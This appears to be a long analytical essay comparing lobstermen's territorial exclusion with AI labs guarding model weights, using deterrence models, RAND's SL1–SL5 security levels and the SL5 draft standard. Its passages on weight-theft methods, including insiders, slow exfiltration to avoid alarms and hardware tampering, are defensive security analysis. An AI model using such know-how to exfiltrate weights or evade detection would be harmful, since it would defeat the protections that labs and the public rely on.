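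These releases did not clearly break a promise, because the labs have no known joint rule against publishing weights. A release weakens the group's exclusion to the extent that the model adds to what outsiders already have. A model weaker than the ones anyone can already download adds very little. One that could find and exploit software flaws as well as Mythos would end Anthropic's control over who has that ability, however carefully Anthropic had chosen its customers. The other labs could criticize the lab that released the model and stop sharing information with it, but a joint boycott might well be illegal.

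A lab can also weaken the other labs' restrictions while keeping its own weights secret. Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos 5 for a small group of customers, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had made its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive, and that this model beat Mythos 5 on key tests. A security firm that Anthropic had turned down might get an equally good model from OpenAI. The firm might not need either lab, since researchers could already find many of the same flaws by other means.

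Anthropic did not expect its restrictions to hold for long. When it expanded Glasswing in June, it predicted that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. It hoped its partners could fix the most important software first.

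## Why is a copied model harder to deter than a poached lobster?

Anthropic can close the account of a Mythos customer who breaks its rules, but it can't cut off someone who has copied the weights, so it has to deter the thief beforehand. Harbor gangs are fairly good at deterring intruders, and Waring and Acheson note that invasions of another gang's ground often fail. An intruder has to return day after day to make any money, so the local men can end his earnings by driving him away, but a thief needs to copy the weights only once.

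Two small calculations show how much this changes. Their numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones, and both assume that people decide based on their average gains and losses.

### What an intruder expects to earn

Suppose an intruder earns *b* dollars a day from traps in another harbor's territory. Each day the local men have a chance *q* of finding the traps. When they do, they cut them loose, and he loses gear worth *L*. If *q* is one in four, he can expect to fish for four days before they find him, and in general for 1/*q* days. He therefore expects to earn *b*/*q* before he loses his gear, and he stays out if

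*b*/*q* < *L*.

In an illustrative case, *b* is $200 and *L* is $2,000, enough to buy 40 traps at $50 each, the price of Alan Miller's. If *q* is 0.25, the intruder expects to earn $800 before losing $2,000, so he stays home. If *q* is 0.05, he lasts 20 days on average and earns $4,000, so the invasion pays even though he eventually loses every trap. To keep him out, the gang needs more than a 10 percent chance of finding him each day.

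He can't get around this by buying new traps and starting again. In the long run he would average *b* − *qL* a day, a loss of $300 when *q* is 0.25 and a profit of $100 when *q* is 0.05.

A gang that can't watch its ground closely can compensate by doing more damage. The trap war between Deer Isle and Mount Desert Island that Brown Political Review describes cost about $23,000 for each of the 15 lobstermen involved. If an intruder earning the illustrative $200 a day expected to lose that much when caught, a 1 percent daily chance of discovery would deter him. But the gang would probably lose some of its own gear in retaliation.

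The model also explains how motors affected the old boundaries. Motors raised *b* by lengthening the season and lowered *q* by opening up ground farther from anyone's harbor.

### What a thief of weights expects to gain

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offense if he expects to gain more from it than from spending his time and resources in some other way.

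For weights, suppose that a thief succeeds with probability *p* and gains *V* if he does. The attempt costs him *c* whether it works or not. He also faces a punishment that would cost him *F*, with probability *r*. He tries if

*pV* > *c* + *rF*.

In the illustrative starting case below, the thief has a 2 percent chance of getting weights worth $100 million to him. The attempt costs $500,000, and he has a 10 percent chance of a punishment as bad as losing $5 million. Each of the other rows changes one number.

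| Illustrative case | Expected gain, *pV* | Expected cost, *c* + *rF* | Does he try? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Punishment twice as severe | $2 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| Thief beyond the reach of the law | $2 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Chance of success cut to 0.5 percent | $0.5 million | $1 million | No |
| Weights worth only $30 million to him | $0.6 million | $1 million | No |

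The punishment would have to be more than three times as severe as in the starting case to deter him. Linwei Ding, for example, got just under a year in prison for stealing Google's trade secrets. It is hard to put a dollar value on a year in prison, but the prospect of one may not deter someone who could sell a leading model. Punishment hardly affects an officer of a foreign intelligence agency, the case in the third row.

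In this model, doubling *r* helps a lab as much as doubling *F*. Becker mentions that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of conviction affects crime more than the severity of the sentence does. If they are right, the lab should care more about catching thieves than about longer sentences. Better security also helps, because it lowers *p* and usually raises *c*.

Discovery hurts a thief of weights much less than it hurts a poacher. At sea, a higher *q* shortens the time an intruder can fish and so reduces what he earns. In the second model, the thief keeps *V* even after the theft is discovered. According to RAND (2024), someone who has the weights needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, which is the structure that the numbers fit into. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The architecture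 is small enough for an engineer to remember, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. The copy will still work if the lab discovers the theft a month later and changes all its passwords.

Discovery hurts a thief who needs to do business in the open. A company that sold a stolen model to American customers could face a court order and lose much of *V*. A criminal gang that runs the model on its own machines loses little by being discovered, and if it has posted the weights online, arresting every member will not get the weights back.

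The first theft may also do most of the harm. Becker assumes that each additional offense usually does more harm than the one before, and asks how many offenses a society should permit, since catching everyone is expensive. This reasoning suits a harbor, where a few strange traps on the outer ground take only a few lobsters and may not be worth a fight. But once one thief has published a model's weights, a second thief who publishes them again does almost no further harm, so a lab can't save money by tolerating a small amount of theft.

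### Copies that nobody misses

Lobstermen can spot a poacher by his buoy, but a lab may not notice that its model has been copied, because the original file is still there. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, which draws on an interview with two of the RAND researchers, warns that advanced attackers can break in and steal the weights without altering the file. They could then misuse the weights without the lab knowing.

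The chance that a thief is punished, *r*, is very small because the lab has to notice the theft, somebody has to work out who did it, and a court or government has to be able to reach him. If, for illustration, the first two steps each have a 50 percent chance and the third has a 20 percent chance, *r* is 5 percent.

RAND says that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes, which makes copying easier to notice or prevent. For example, two terabytes would take almost two days to leave a lab over a connection of 100 megabits a second. A thief who had to slow down to 1 megabit a second to avoid setting off an alarm would need about six months, and by then the lab might have a better model. Most of the staff who work with weights also don't need to read the whole file, so a lab can give them tools that let them use the model but not copy it.

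These measures protect against theft over the network better than against physical theft. OpenAI delivered o3's weights to Los Alamos in briefcases, and an insider with a few disks could take a model without sending anything through the lab's network connection.

Because a careful thief leaves few traces, the lack of any confirmed theft of weights is only weak evidence that none has happened. RAND knows of at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, perhaps two, and cites news reports about Meta's first LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Meta learned of its leak because somebody posted the files. If an intelligence agency had quietly kept a copy, Meta might never have found out.

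An unnoticed theft also misleads people preparing for the model's wider release. Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners a head start in fixing their software. If someone had already stolen Mythos, the partners would have had less time than they thought.

### More labs, more chances

So far the thief has faced only one lab, but he may have several comparable models to choose from.

Let *p* now stand for the chance that somebody steals a given lab's weights in a given year, and suppose that *n* labs hold comparable models for *T* years. A lab gets through one year safely with probability 1 − *p*. All the labs have to do so in every year to prevent any theft, so the chance of at least one is

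1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*).

With an illustrative *p* of 2 percent and *T* of three years, the chance is about 6 percent for one lab and 26 percent for five. To bring the five labs' combined risk down to 6 percent, each would have to cut its yearly risk to about 0.4 percent.

Real labs are not equally careful. Suppose, again for illustration, that four labs each have a 1 percent yearly risk of theft and a fifth has a 10 percent risk. The chance of at least one theft within three years is about 35 percent. Halving the risk at all four careful labs lowers that chance to 31 percent, while halving it at the careless lab alone lowers it to 24 percent. The leading lab might therefore do more good by helping a weaker competitor with its security than by improving its own, although its shareholders might object.

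In a harbor, the same arithmetic helps the defenders. If each lobsterman has an illustrative 3 percent chance of noticing a strange buoy on a given day, the chance that at least one notices it is 6 percent with two men and 26 percent with ten. Each new gang member watches the same water, whereas a new lab in a group may pass on useful warnings but also gives thieves another place to look for a comparable model.

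The formula assumes that a theft at one lab doesn't change the chance of a theft at another. This is probably wrong, because labs rent machines from the same few cloud companies and use much of the same software, so a single flaw could expose several of them at once. If each lab's risk stays at the illustrative 2 percent, thefts that tend to happen together make it less likely that any happen at all. In the extreme case, where all five labs are always robbed together, the chance of a theft within three years is again 6 percent, but the thief gets five models.

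Thefts may also rarely coincide, because a thief who has robbed one lab may have no need to rob another. With the same 2 percent chance of theft for each lab in each year, the chance of at least one theft could then be as high as 30 percent. *p* will also change if a lab's better defenses send attackers to another lab.

### Buying a few months

A lab may not need to keep its weights secret for long. A stolen model is worth most to a competitor while nobody else has one as good, so *V* falls as others catch up. Suppose the lab starts with a five-month lead, and the thief in the starting case gains $20 million for each month of lead that remains. The weights are worth $100 million to him on the first day but only $50 million after two and a half months, by which point trying to steal them is no longer profitable.

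A shorter wait also gives thieves fewer chances. If each lab has the illustrative 2 percent annual risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft among five labs is about 4 percent over five months, compared with 26 percent over three years. The longer-term risk remains because the labs will have newer models to guard, but a competitor would gain a few months from each theft, not a permanent advantage.

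The lag of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how much time the labs have. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a publicly available closed model first scoring as high as an open model and the open model's weights becoming public. The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears, so by December 3 it was 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

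The same catching up happened with older models. SemiAnalysis found that by December 2024 DeepSeek V3 had roughly matched GPT-4o, which had come out about seven months earlier.

A model's hacking ability is a better guide to its danger than a general score. In mid-2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave open models 70 short security tasks and some longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open model GLM-5.2 four months behind the best closed models on the short tasks and almost seven months behind on the long attacks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI gives less weight to the long attacks because it had fewer of them, and the simulated networks had no defenders.

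In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3.

It is less clear whether open models are closer in hacking than in general ability. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, likened GLM-5.2's hacking to that of a model from February 2026 but its overall ability to that of one from December 2025. However, the research group Epoch AI estimated an average general lag of four months in the first part of 2026, which is shorter than Barry's figure for hacking. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public but eight to ten where they are private. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to public questions.

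A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The four-month lag that Epoch AI estimated amounted to 8 points on its index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months later. All these estimates start from the day a closed model became available for testing, so a thief inside a lab could gain a longer lead by taking a model the public has not seen.

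### When the danger outlasts the lead

The argument for delay applies best to commercial rivals. A model loses its commercial value when everyone has something as good, but that is also when the most people can misuse it.

A criminal needs only a model that can beat his target's defenses, not the best one available. GLM-5.3 was months behind the leading closed models in hacking, yet in October 2026 researchers used it to attack Firefox. They worked from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Such fixes show an attacker where the flaws are. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the researchers produced working exploits for six releases of the browser, which needed only a click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each.

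Old abilities also get cheaper to use. One of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 to run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. An ability that needs a data center when a lab first guards it may run on a home computer by the time the lab no longer cares about its lead.

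Delay can still prevent harm if defenders use the time. AISI describes the lag as a chance for those with access to the best closed models to prepare before others get the same abilities without safeguards. It cautions that its estimate of the lag does not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

People disagree about how quickly defenders can adapt. Clem Delangue, head of the open-model host Hugging Face, told The Next Web (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*) that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right about different targets.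 A browser company can send a fix to most of its users fairly quickly, but a hospital may depend on old machines that nobody updates. If, for example, the hospital needs two years to replace them and the labs' exclusion lasts six months, the hospital is exposed for the remaining eighteen months.

Some dangers have no quick fix. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American comparison models. If a later open model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, no software update could stop the pathogen, and the labs would need to have delayed that model long enough for vaccines or better detection to be ready.

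The labs don't control how long their security can keep dangerous abilities scarce, because another developer can publish a comparable model as soon as it has one. Good security could keep those abilities scarce for years if such developers held back their most dangerous models, but if they keep publishing at the current pace, even perfect security will delay access only by the months until the next release.

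## What happened at sea when the outsider had a government behind it?

A lobsterman who keeps losing traps in another harbor's water eventually runs out of money or patience. A government can keep him fishing there by lending him money, giving him a license or paying his fines. Fishermen in Brazil, New England and Canada have faced rivals with some kind of government support, and cutting the rivals' gear rarely ended the dispute.

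### Cheap nets at Valença

The worst collapse happened in the estuary at Valença, Brazil, after government-arranged loans for nylon nets brought in wealthy newcomers. Fishing there had also started violently early in the 20th century, with men fighting over the best spots and over the damage done when different kinds of gear tangled. According to Schlager and Ostrom, the rules the fishermen then made for sharing the estuary served them well for several decades.

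But the rules only divided the fish among the established fishermen, who had no practice in keeping people out. A Maine harbor gang would have started with a warning and might have scared a newcomer off before he had invested much. The newcomers in Valença had already bought their nets, and they hired crews, so they did not risk a beating themselves. The crews were new to fishing and probably had few friends to lose among the established fishermen.

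The government wanted to modernize fishing, and it could change who was able to win the fight without taking sides. The established fishermen had no peaceful answer to the new nets, and violence did not restore the old rules, because everyone began grabbing whatever spots he could. A government could similarly help an AI developer compete with the closed group by giving it cheap computing power.

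The fishermen of the Ayvalik-Haylazli lagoon in Turkey are in a stronger position. Their government leases the lagoon to a cooperative, and only people who have lived in one of three nearby villages for at least six months and have no wage job can join. Members patrol the boundary and chase off or catch intruders, including three outside boats in 1983. They police the lagoon themselves, as a harbor gang does, but a rich outsider with a new net would have no legal right to fish there.

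### Factory ships off New England

From the early 1950s, more than 200 foreign ships worked the fishing grounds off the northeastern United States. In *Lessons for the Future from 50 Years of Maine Fisheries*, Alden (2023), a former state fisheries commissioner, describes vessels 200 to 400 feet long from the Soviet bloc, Europe, Japan and Korea, with their own factory ships, hospital ships and oil tankers. These fleets devastated the stocks in the 1960s. Alden says they moved between New England, Newfoundland, Norway and West Africa as the fishing changed.

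The lobstermen's usual sanction, cutting an intruder's buoys, did not work against these ships because they towed their nets or drew them around schools of fish. Soviet captains also did not need a Maine harbor's help with a broken engine. Most of this fishing took place beyond the harbor gangs' territories, and Maine's fishermen and politicians asked Washington for a 200-mile limit.

Lobsters got legal protection before most fish because of how they move. They mostly walk, although they can dart backward by flicking their tails. A 1958 treaty gave each coastal state exclusive rights to creatures on its continental shelf, the shallow seabed that extends from its coast, if they can move only in constant contact with the bottom. This excluded swimming fish such as cod, which anyone could catch outside a country's own waters.

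*Estimated Economic Impact of Declaring Lobsters to Be Creatures* (Vondruska, 1972), a draft for the Commerce Department, estimated what treating lobsters as creatures of the continental shelf, still only a proposal in May 1972, would be worth to the US economy. Nearly all the benefit depended on other countries not copying the rule. If foreign boats stopped catching lobster and shrimp on the American shelf while American boats kept fishing abroad, the US would gain $16 million to $20 million. If every country kept to its own shelf, the result would range from a loss of $2.1 million to a gain of $1.1 million.

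In January 1974, before the 200-mile limit existed, Congress required foreign boats to get American permission to take lobsters from the US shelf. Later that year, the Senate Armed Services Committee (1974) considered a bill to create the limit. The bill would have excluded foreign ships unless they had authorization and paid a fee, with criminal penalties for violations.

The final law passed in 1976. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-265* (1996), a later amended version, bars foreign fishing in the zone after February 28, 1977, unless the government authorizes it. The ban also covers continental shelf species beyond the zone. At first, the United States let foreign fleets keep fishing under a catch limit. *Time* reported that they could take 2 million metric tons, down from an estimated 3.3 million in 1974, and that Washington had persuaded the fishing nations to sign agreements in advance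 to respect the limit.

The law gradually got rid of the foreign fleets, but that protected the fish only until American boats could catch as many themselves. Alden recalls the subsidized rush to modernize those boats after the law passed. By the early 1990s, many spawning areas for groundfish, such as cod and haddock, had collapsed. In 2022 only 35 boats landed groundfish in Maine, and they brought in a fifth of what boats had landed in the depleted years before the law.

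### How states came to accept 200 miles

No higher government could enforce the American limit against the Soviet Union or Japan. States are in roughly the position of harbor gangs, since each can claim water but has to get its neighbors to respect the claim. *Property Rights to the World's (Linear) Ocean Fisheries in Customary International Law* (Barrett, 2023) models how states came to accept the exclusive economic zone, the area up to 200 nautical miles from shore where a coastal state controls fishing.

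Customary international law consists of rules that states follow because they believe they have to, even without a treaty. A state proposes a new rule by acting on it, and other states copy it, tolerate it or object. Chile claimed 200 miles of sea in 1947 to protect its whaling industry. The whaling company behind the idea had wanted only 50 miles, but its lawyer insisted on a precedent, and the one they found was a wartime security zone that a map in a Chilean publication wrongly showed as 200 miles wide.

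Peru and Ecuador soon made similar claims, but the United States objected and few others followed. The rule won general acceptance only in the 1970s, after many newly independent states and much better fishing boats had changed what governments wanted. Britain opposed Iceland's 200-mile claim in 1975 but extended its own fishing zone to 200 miles in 1977.

Barrett pictures the ocean as a wheel. Each country has a port on the rim, with a line of water running from it to the hub. A fleet can fish along its own line or travel through the hub to fish along another country's. First each country claims a zone. A claim becomes law only if other countries generally make the same one. Then each fleet decides how far to go and how much to fish.

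Suppose the fish stay near the shore. In simplified notation, a foreign fleet makes the trip if

*aR* > *c* + *kd*.

*R* is what the foreign fleet would earn from a day's fishing if it had access to the whole ground, after the local fleet has reduced the stock, and *a* is the share of the ground outside the local country's zone. The foreign fleet pays *c* a day for its boats and crews, plus *k* for each mile of the distance *d*. Widening the zone lowers *a*, and at some point the trip is no longer worthwhile.

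In an illustrative case, the fish live within 100 miles of the shore, and the foreign port is 600 miles away by way of the hub. A day's fishing costs $1,000 plus $4 per mile, so a foreign fleet that fishes right up to the shore pays $3,400 a day. The table assumes that when no other fleet is fishing there, the local fleet fishes the amount that maximizes its profit.

| Earnings per day from an unfished stock | Earnings after the local fleet has fished, *R* | Zone that makes foreigners leave |
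|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $3,200 | None needed |
| $10,000 | $5,700 | About 43 miles |
| $20,000 | $10,700 | About 71 miles |

Better boats can move a country from the first row to the third. If its zone is too narrow, foreign fleets keep fishing outside it, but any zone wide enough to prevent this works equally well. States therefore only had to agree on a width that was large enough, and Chile's 200 nautical miles, though arrived at by accident, was already familiar.

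For tuna and other fish that cross the whole ocean, however, a government that expects others to copy its claim does better to leave the sea open. Each country would like to close its own water if the others left theirs open, but if everyone does it, each fleet loses access to most of the ocean while just as many fleets go on catching the same fish. In the Commerce Department's lobster estimate, most of the American gain similarly disappeared once other countries closed their shelves too.

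Barrett's best evidence that states hold back for this reason comes from the Grand Banks, where the continental shelf extends beyond Canada's 200-mile limit. Foreign fleets had overfished the outer part for years, but in 2002 a Canadian parliamentary committee rejected a proposal to take control of it, partly because few other countries would benefit from a rule extending national zones to the whole shelf. In 1995, however, Canada had seized a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, just outside the limit.

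The model explains why states make the same claim better than it explains why ships obey it. Barrett leaves enforcement for later research but cites a 2019 study by Englander that found substantially less unauthorized fishing just inside the zones than just outside them, so the boundary seems to affect what ships do.

### When a government pays the fines

Barrett also considers a regional sea where coastal states want to exclude fleets from far away. The two sides want different rules, and which rule prevails depends on their relative power. The clearest example is the "Tuna War" off Chile, Ecuador and Peru. The United States insisted that coastal states had no right to control tuna and urged American boats to ignore the coastal states' zones. Those states fined the boats and seized their catches, and the US government reimbursed the owners.

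A government can defeat deterrence simply by reimbursing the intruder. In the earlier calculation, an intruder stays out of a harbor if he expects to lose more in gear than he earns. If his government replaces everything he loses, local fishermen can cut his traps all year without giving him a financial reason to leave. A state that wanted another country's model weights could similarly pay a thief's costs and protect him from prosecution.

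The American tuna crews eventually tired of the conflict anyway and moved to the central and western Pacific. The island states there acted together, and the Soviet Union was willing to negotiate for access. Most of the tuna catch came from inside the states' zones, so fleets could not easily do without their permission. In 1987 the United States agreed to pay for access, and in 1991 it dropped its legal exception for tuna.

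In 2008 eight Pacific island states refused to license foreign ships to fish in their zones unless the ships also stayed out of certain patches of open sea between those zones. The states had no right to close the patches, but they controlled access to their own zones, which the foreign fleets needed more.

### Who makes the rules inside the boundary

Maine's harbor gangs kept their informal territories after the United States took over the offshore boundary, and later got a vote on some local rules through the 1995 zone law. Southwest Nova Scotia's lobstermen fared worse. *Weak feedbacks, governance mismatches, and the robustness of social-ecological systems* (Barnett and Anderies, 2014) studies a group of communities there that researchers call Port Lameron. In the 1970s its fishermen defended their grounds much as Maine's did, by shunning and threatening rule-breakers and cutting their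 gear.

Canada claimed its own 200-mile fishing zone in 1977, after foreign trawlers had nearly destroyed its groundfish. The federal government took control of the inshore fisheries as well. Provincial governments had recognized the local customs, but federal officials thought that these customs left the sea open to everyone and that only regulation from above could protect it.

This led to a long quarrel between the lobstermen and the government that had removed the foreign ships. In 1983, during a dispute over trap limits, about 100 fishermen burned and sank two federal patrol vessels. An official district line also separated Port Lameron's fishermen from some of the grounds their families had fished. Fishermen on the other side reported them for crossing it, and officers charged them with fishing illegally.

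Barnett and Anderies found that customs had weakened by 2012. Many lobstermen complained that others no longer kept their traps at a fair distance. Some had learned to use the federal rules against competitors. Most paid dues to a fishing organization, but 61 percent seldom or never went to its meetings, often because they thought the government had already decided. Technology and lobster prices had changed too, so the government was probably not the only cause. But Maine's lobstermen had organized and lobbied for local control, and got much more of it.

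### Two governments at Machias Seal Island

Machias Seal Island is a 20-acre bird sanctuary about 12 miles from Cutler, Maine, and about as far from Grand Manan Island in New Brunswick. Both countries claim the island and the lobster grounds around it, which are known as the gray zone. The Maine Department of Marine Resources' *Notice of Agency Rule-Making Adoption* puts the gray zone at about 210 square miles, while Bangor Daily News (2025) puts it at 280. An international court in The Hague drew a sea boundary in 1984, but both countries had asked it to start the line beyond the island, so the ruling did not settle who owns the island.

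In Fishermen's Voice's *Fishing the Gray Zone*, the Cutler lobsterman John Drouin says that American and Canadian boats once stayed on their own sides of an informal line, although he admits that some people crossed it. Few boats from either country went that far out. Drouin dates the current trouble to 2002, when Canadians began to fish there in large numbers. The grounds have since become more valuable. The annual lobster catch in Washington County, the easternmost part of Maine, was worth less than $37 million in 2004 and $96 million in 2024.

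A Cutler fisherman can still cut a Canadian's traps, but he can't treat the Canadian as an outsider without rights. The Canadian has a license from a government that considers the water Canadian, and he can call on its officers. Drouin told the Bangor Daily News in June 2025 that the fishermen had shouted at each other over the radio but had not fought. Their gear also tangles, and hauling it apart in the strong currents can injure people.

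Officers have had a harder time than Drouin's account suggests. According to SeafoodSource's *Knives out on Maine-Canada border*, by September 2024 a Canadian union said that people had threatened and attacked fisheries officers with shotguns, knives and bear spray. As many as 35 percent of the officers assigned to patrols in the area were refusing to go. American officers had also caused friction in 2018, when US Border Patrol agents stopped at least 10 Canadian fishing boats within two weeks. A Canadian fishermen's representative quoted by Saving Seafood called this the first routine patrolling in 25 years.

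Since neither side can exclude the other, neither has much reason to save lobsters for later. Maine's lobstermen must throw back very large lobsters, which produce the most eggs, but Canadians may keep them. New England News Collaborative's *Collins, State Working To Level Playing Field for Maine, Canadian Lobstermen* reported that Maine had loosened a rule of its own, giving its lobstermen extra hours at sea in the gray zone to help them compete.

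In June 2025 a Trump administration official restated the old US position that the island was US territory, while Canada continued to run the lighthouse there. Drouin wanted at least an agreement to manage the zone together. Saving Seafood reported that Representative Jared Golden of Maine later asked the US trade representative for common fishing rules, ahead of the July 2026 review of the US-Mexico-Canada trade agreement. But Canada suspended trade negotiations on August 21, 2026, hours before new American tariffs took effect, according to the law firm Gowling WLG (2026). The suspension made a settlement through trade talks less likely.

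### Mi'kmaq traps in Nova Scotia

In Nova Scotia, lobstermen used their old methods against people who had a treaty right to fish. The Supreme Court of Canada had recognized that right in 1999, in the case of Donald Marshall Jr., a Mi'kmaq man who had caught and sold eels. It ruled that treaties from 1760 and 1761 gave his people the right to earn a "moderate livelihood" from fishing. According to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, the right covers 34 Indigenous communities. Two months after the ruling, the court added that governments could still regulate such fishing, for example to conserve the stock.

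Some non-Indigenous fishermen responded to the first ruling by destroying traps. UBC Wiki's *Lobster Fishery Conflicts In Nova Scotia, Canada*, a student project, puts the damage at $210,000.

The conflict resumed in 2020, when the Sipekne'katik First Nation started its own lobster fishery in St. Mary's Bay, outside the commercial season and without commercial licenses. In August a fisherman from another First Nation, Matthew Cope, set 150 traps in southwest Nova Scotia. He attached plastic-covered cards with his name, photograph and registry number, and a note that he was fishing under a treaty. Donovan and Googoo write in Hakai Magazine that he was prepared for trouble. The cards explained his legal claim, but they also identified the traps as his to anyone who might cut the lines. That October, crowds surrounded buildings that stored Mi'kmaq lobster, and fire destroyed one of them.

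The commercial lobstermen had reasons to be angry. They had to stop fishing from the end of May until late November, and Barnett and Anderies report that a license in the district cost more than 500,000 Canadian dollars. Their association, the Unified Fisheries Conservation Alliance, argued that the summer fishing was illegal and threatened the stock. But a crowd at a wharf cannot determine how far a treaty right extends. Similarly, a group of labs that refused a customer on its own judgment could be refusing someone with a legal right to be served.

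Canada recognized a treaty right to fish, but its officers seized Sipekne'katik traps in the bay. The First Nation sued in 2021 and dropped the case in June 2025. The association's president, quoted in iNFOnews' *Mi’kmaq band drops legal case on N.S. lobster fishery*, took this as an admission of poaching, although dropping a lawsuit does not settle whether the fishing was poaching.

The association had filed its own suit in 2024, asking the court whether the treaty right covered commercial lobster fishing in St. Mary's Bay. Justice Ann E. Smith dismissed it in July 2026. She held that the association had no standing and that the First Nation could decide how and when to discuss its rights with Canada, according to BNN Bloomberg's *N.S. court dismisses claim by fisheries group* (2026). The First Nation and Canada were already in talks. The association said in August that it would appeal,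 according to Turtle Island News' *N.S. fishers plan appeal after court dismisses lobster treaty rights case* (2026).

Trap-cutting has not kept Indigenous fishers out of the region's fisheries. The yearly commercial catch of the treaty nations in Atlantic Canada grew from $3 million to $208.5 million across all species by 2021, or 7.1 percent of the total. The lobstermen of St. Mary's Bay can still make a neighbor's season very difficult, but Canada and the First Nation are now negotiating over who may fish there.

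## Can a group of labs keep a foreign state out?

A Mi'kmaq fisherman in Nova Scotia has a treaty right to fish, but he has to leave his traps in the water, where an angry neighbor can cut them. A foreign intelligence agency that copies a lab's weights leaves nothing the lab can damage in retaliation. The labs therefore have to prevent the copying, and so far they are not equipped to stop a capable state.

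### RAND's five levels

Labs and their critics rate security on a scale from SL1 to SL5, which comes from RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and described a security level to match each class.

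| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence services | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
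| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND also listed 38 ways of getting at weights. Some use software, such as stealing a password or running unauthorized code. Others involve entering a building, tampering with equipment before the lab receives it, or recruiting an employee. A few apply only to AI systems. RAND included a method if it had succeeded in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to appear, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

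The experts then scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. The scores are rough averages, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. A lab's place on the scale therefore reflects informed judgment about which attackers it could stop and does not give the odds of a theft.

The classes may also be shifting, because they depend on how many people an operation needs. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes hackers who misused the company's models between December 2025 and August 2026, and concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals. If ten people can now do what took a hundred in 2024, a lab that has reached SL3 may no longer be safe from a crime syndicate. Defenders have the same tools, so the change may not favor attackers overall, but a lab can't assume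 that a level it reached two years ago still protects it from the same attackers.

### What SL5 would require

RAND described SL5 in general terms. A nonprofit called the SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is turning that description into detailed requirements with the help of about 100 specialists from labs, data centers and government. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out in March 2026 and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Its acknowledgements include senior security officers at Anthropic and OpenAI, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

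The design puts a lab's research on a network with no outside connections. Inside that network, the machines that hold the weights are kept in more restricted areas, which the draft calls weight enclaves.

| Requirement | What it costs the lab |
|---|---|
| No connection to outside networks | The lab can't serve customers from this network, or simply download a tool |
| Only tested and signed code runs in an enclave | Researchers can't write and try out code there as they go |
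| Each enclave stays in one building, with a physical cap on how fast data can leave | Training one model across several sites may be impossible, and large transfers go by encrypted disk |
| Shielded rooms, normally without windows, and no wireless devices | New buildings, which the lab has to plan years ahead |
| Two cleared people present at all times, and an escort for everyone else | More staff for the same work |
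| Interviews with staff and their references, close monitoring, and restrictions after they leave | Slower hiring and less privacy |
| Quarantine and screening for all data from outside | Delays while people check what the automated filters flag |

The rule about buildings could change how labs train their largest models, which they may want to spread across distant data centers. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could train separately and exchange their results once a day by delivering disks. They would drop the rule if someone could show that long-distance encrypted links are safe from a state, but they do not yet know whether this is possible.

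Today's chips are not secure enough for an enclave either. They would have to protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the computer around them or opened the hardware. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for part of their protection, and commercial chips generally aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* calls for research into stronger hardware protection for uses where current protection is inadequate.

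A lab could hardly run its ordinary business under these rules. It sells access to its models over the internet, and a copy moved off the closed network to serve customers loses that network's protection. The draft is mainly meant for a lab that is close to automating AI research and earns more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it.

Anthropic already keeps one model to itself, which its *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls Model 2. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 was only about a month of progress ahead of Mythos 5 on a general index, but it scored 62.8 percent to Mythos 5's 50.3 percent on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers. Such a model would be very valuable to a state with its own AI program, and Anthropic could keep it on a closed network without losing any customers.

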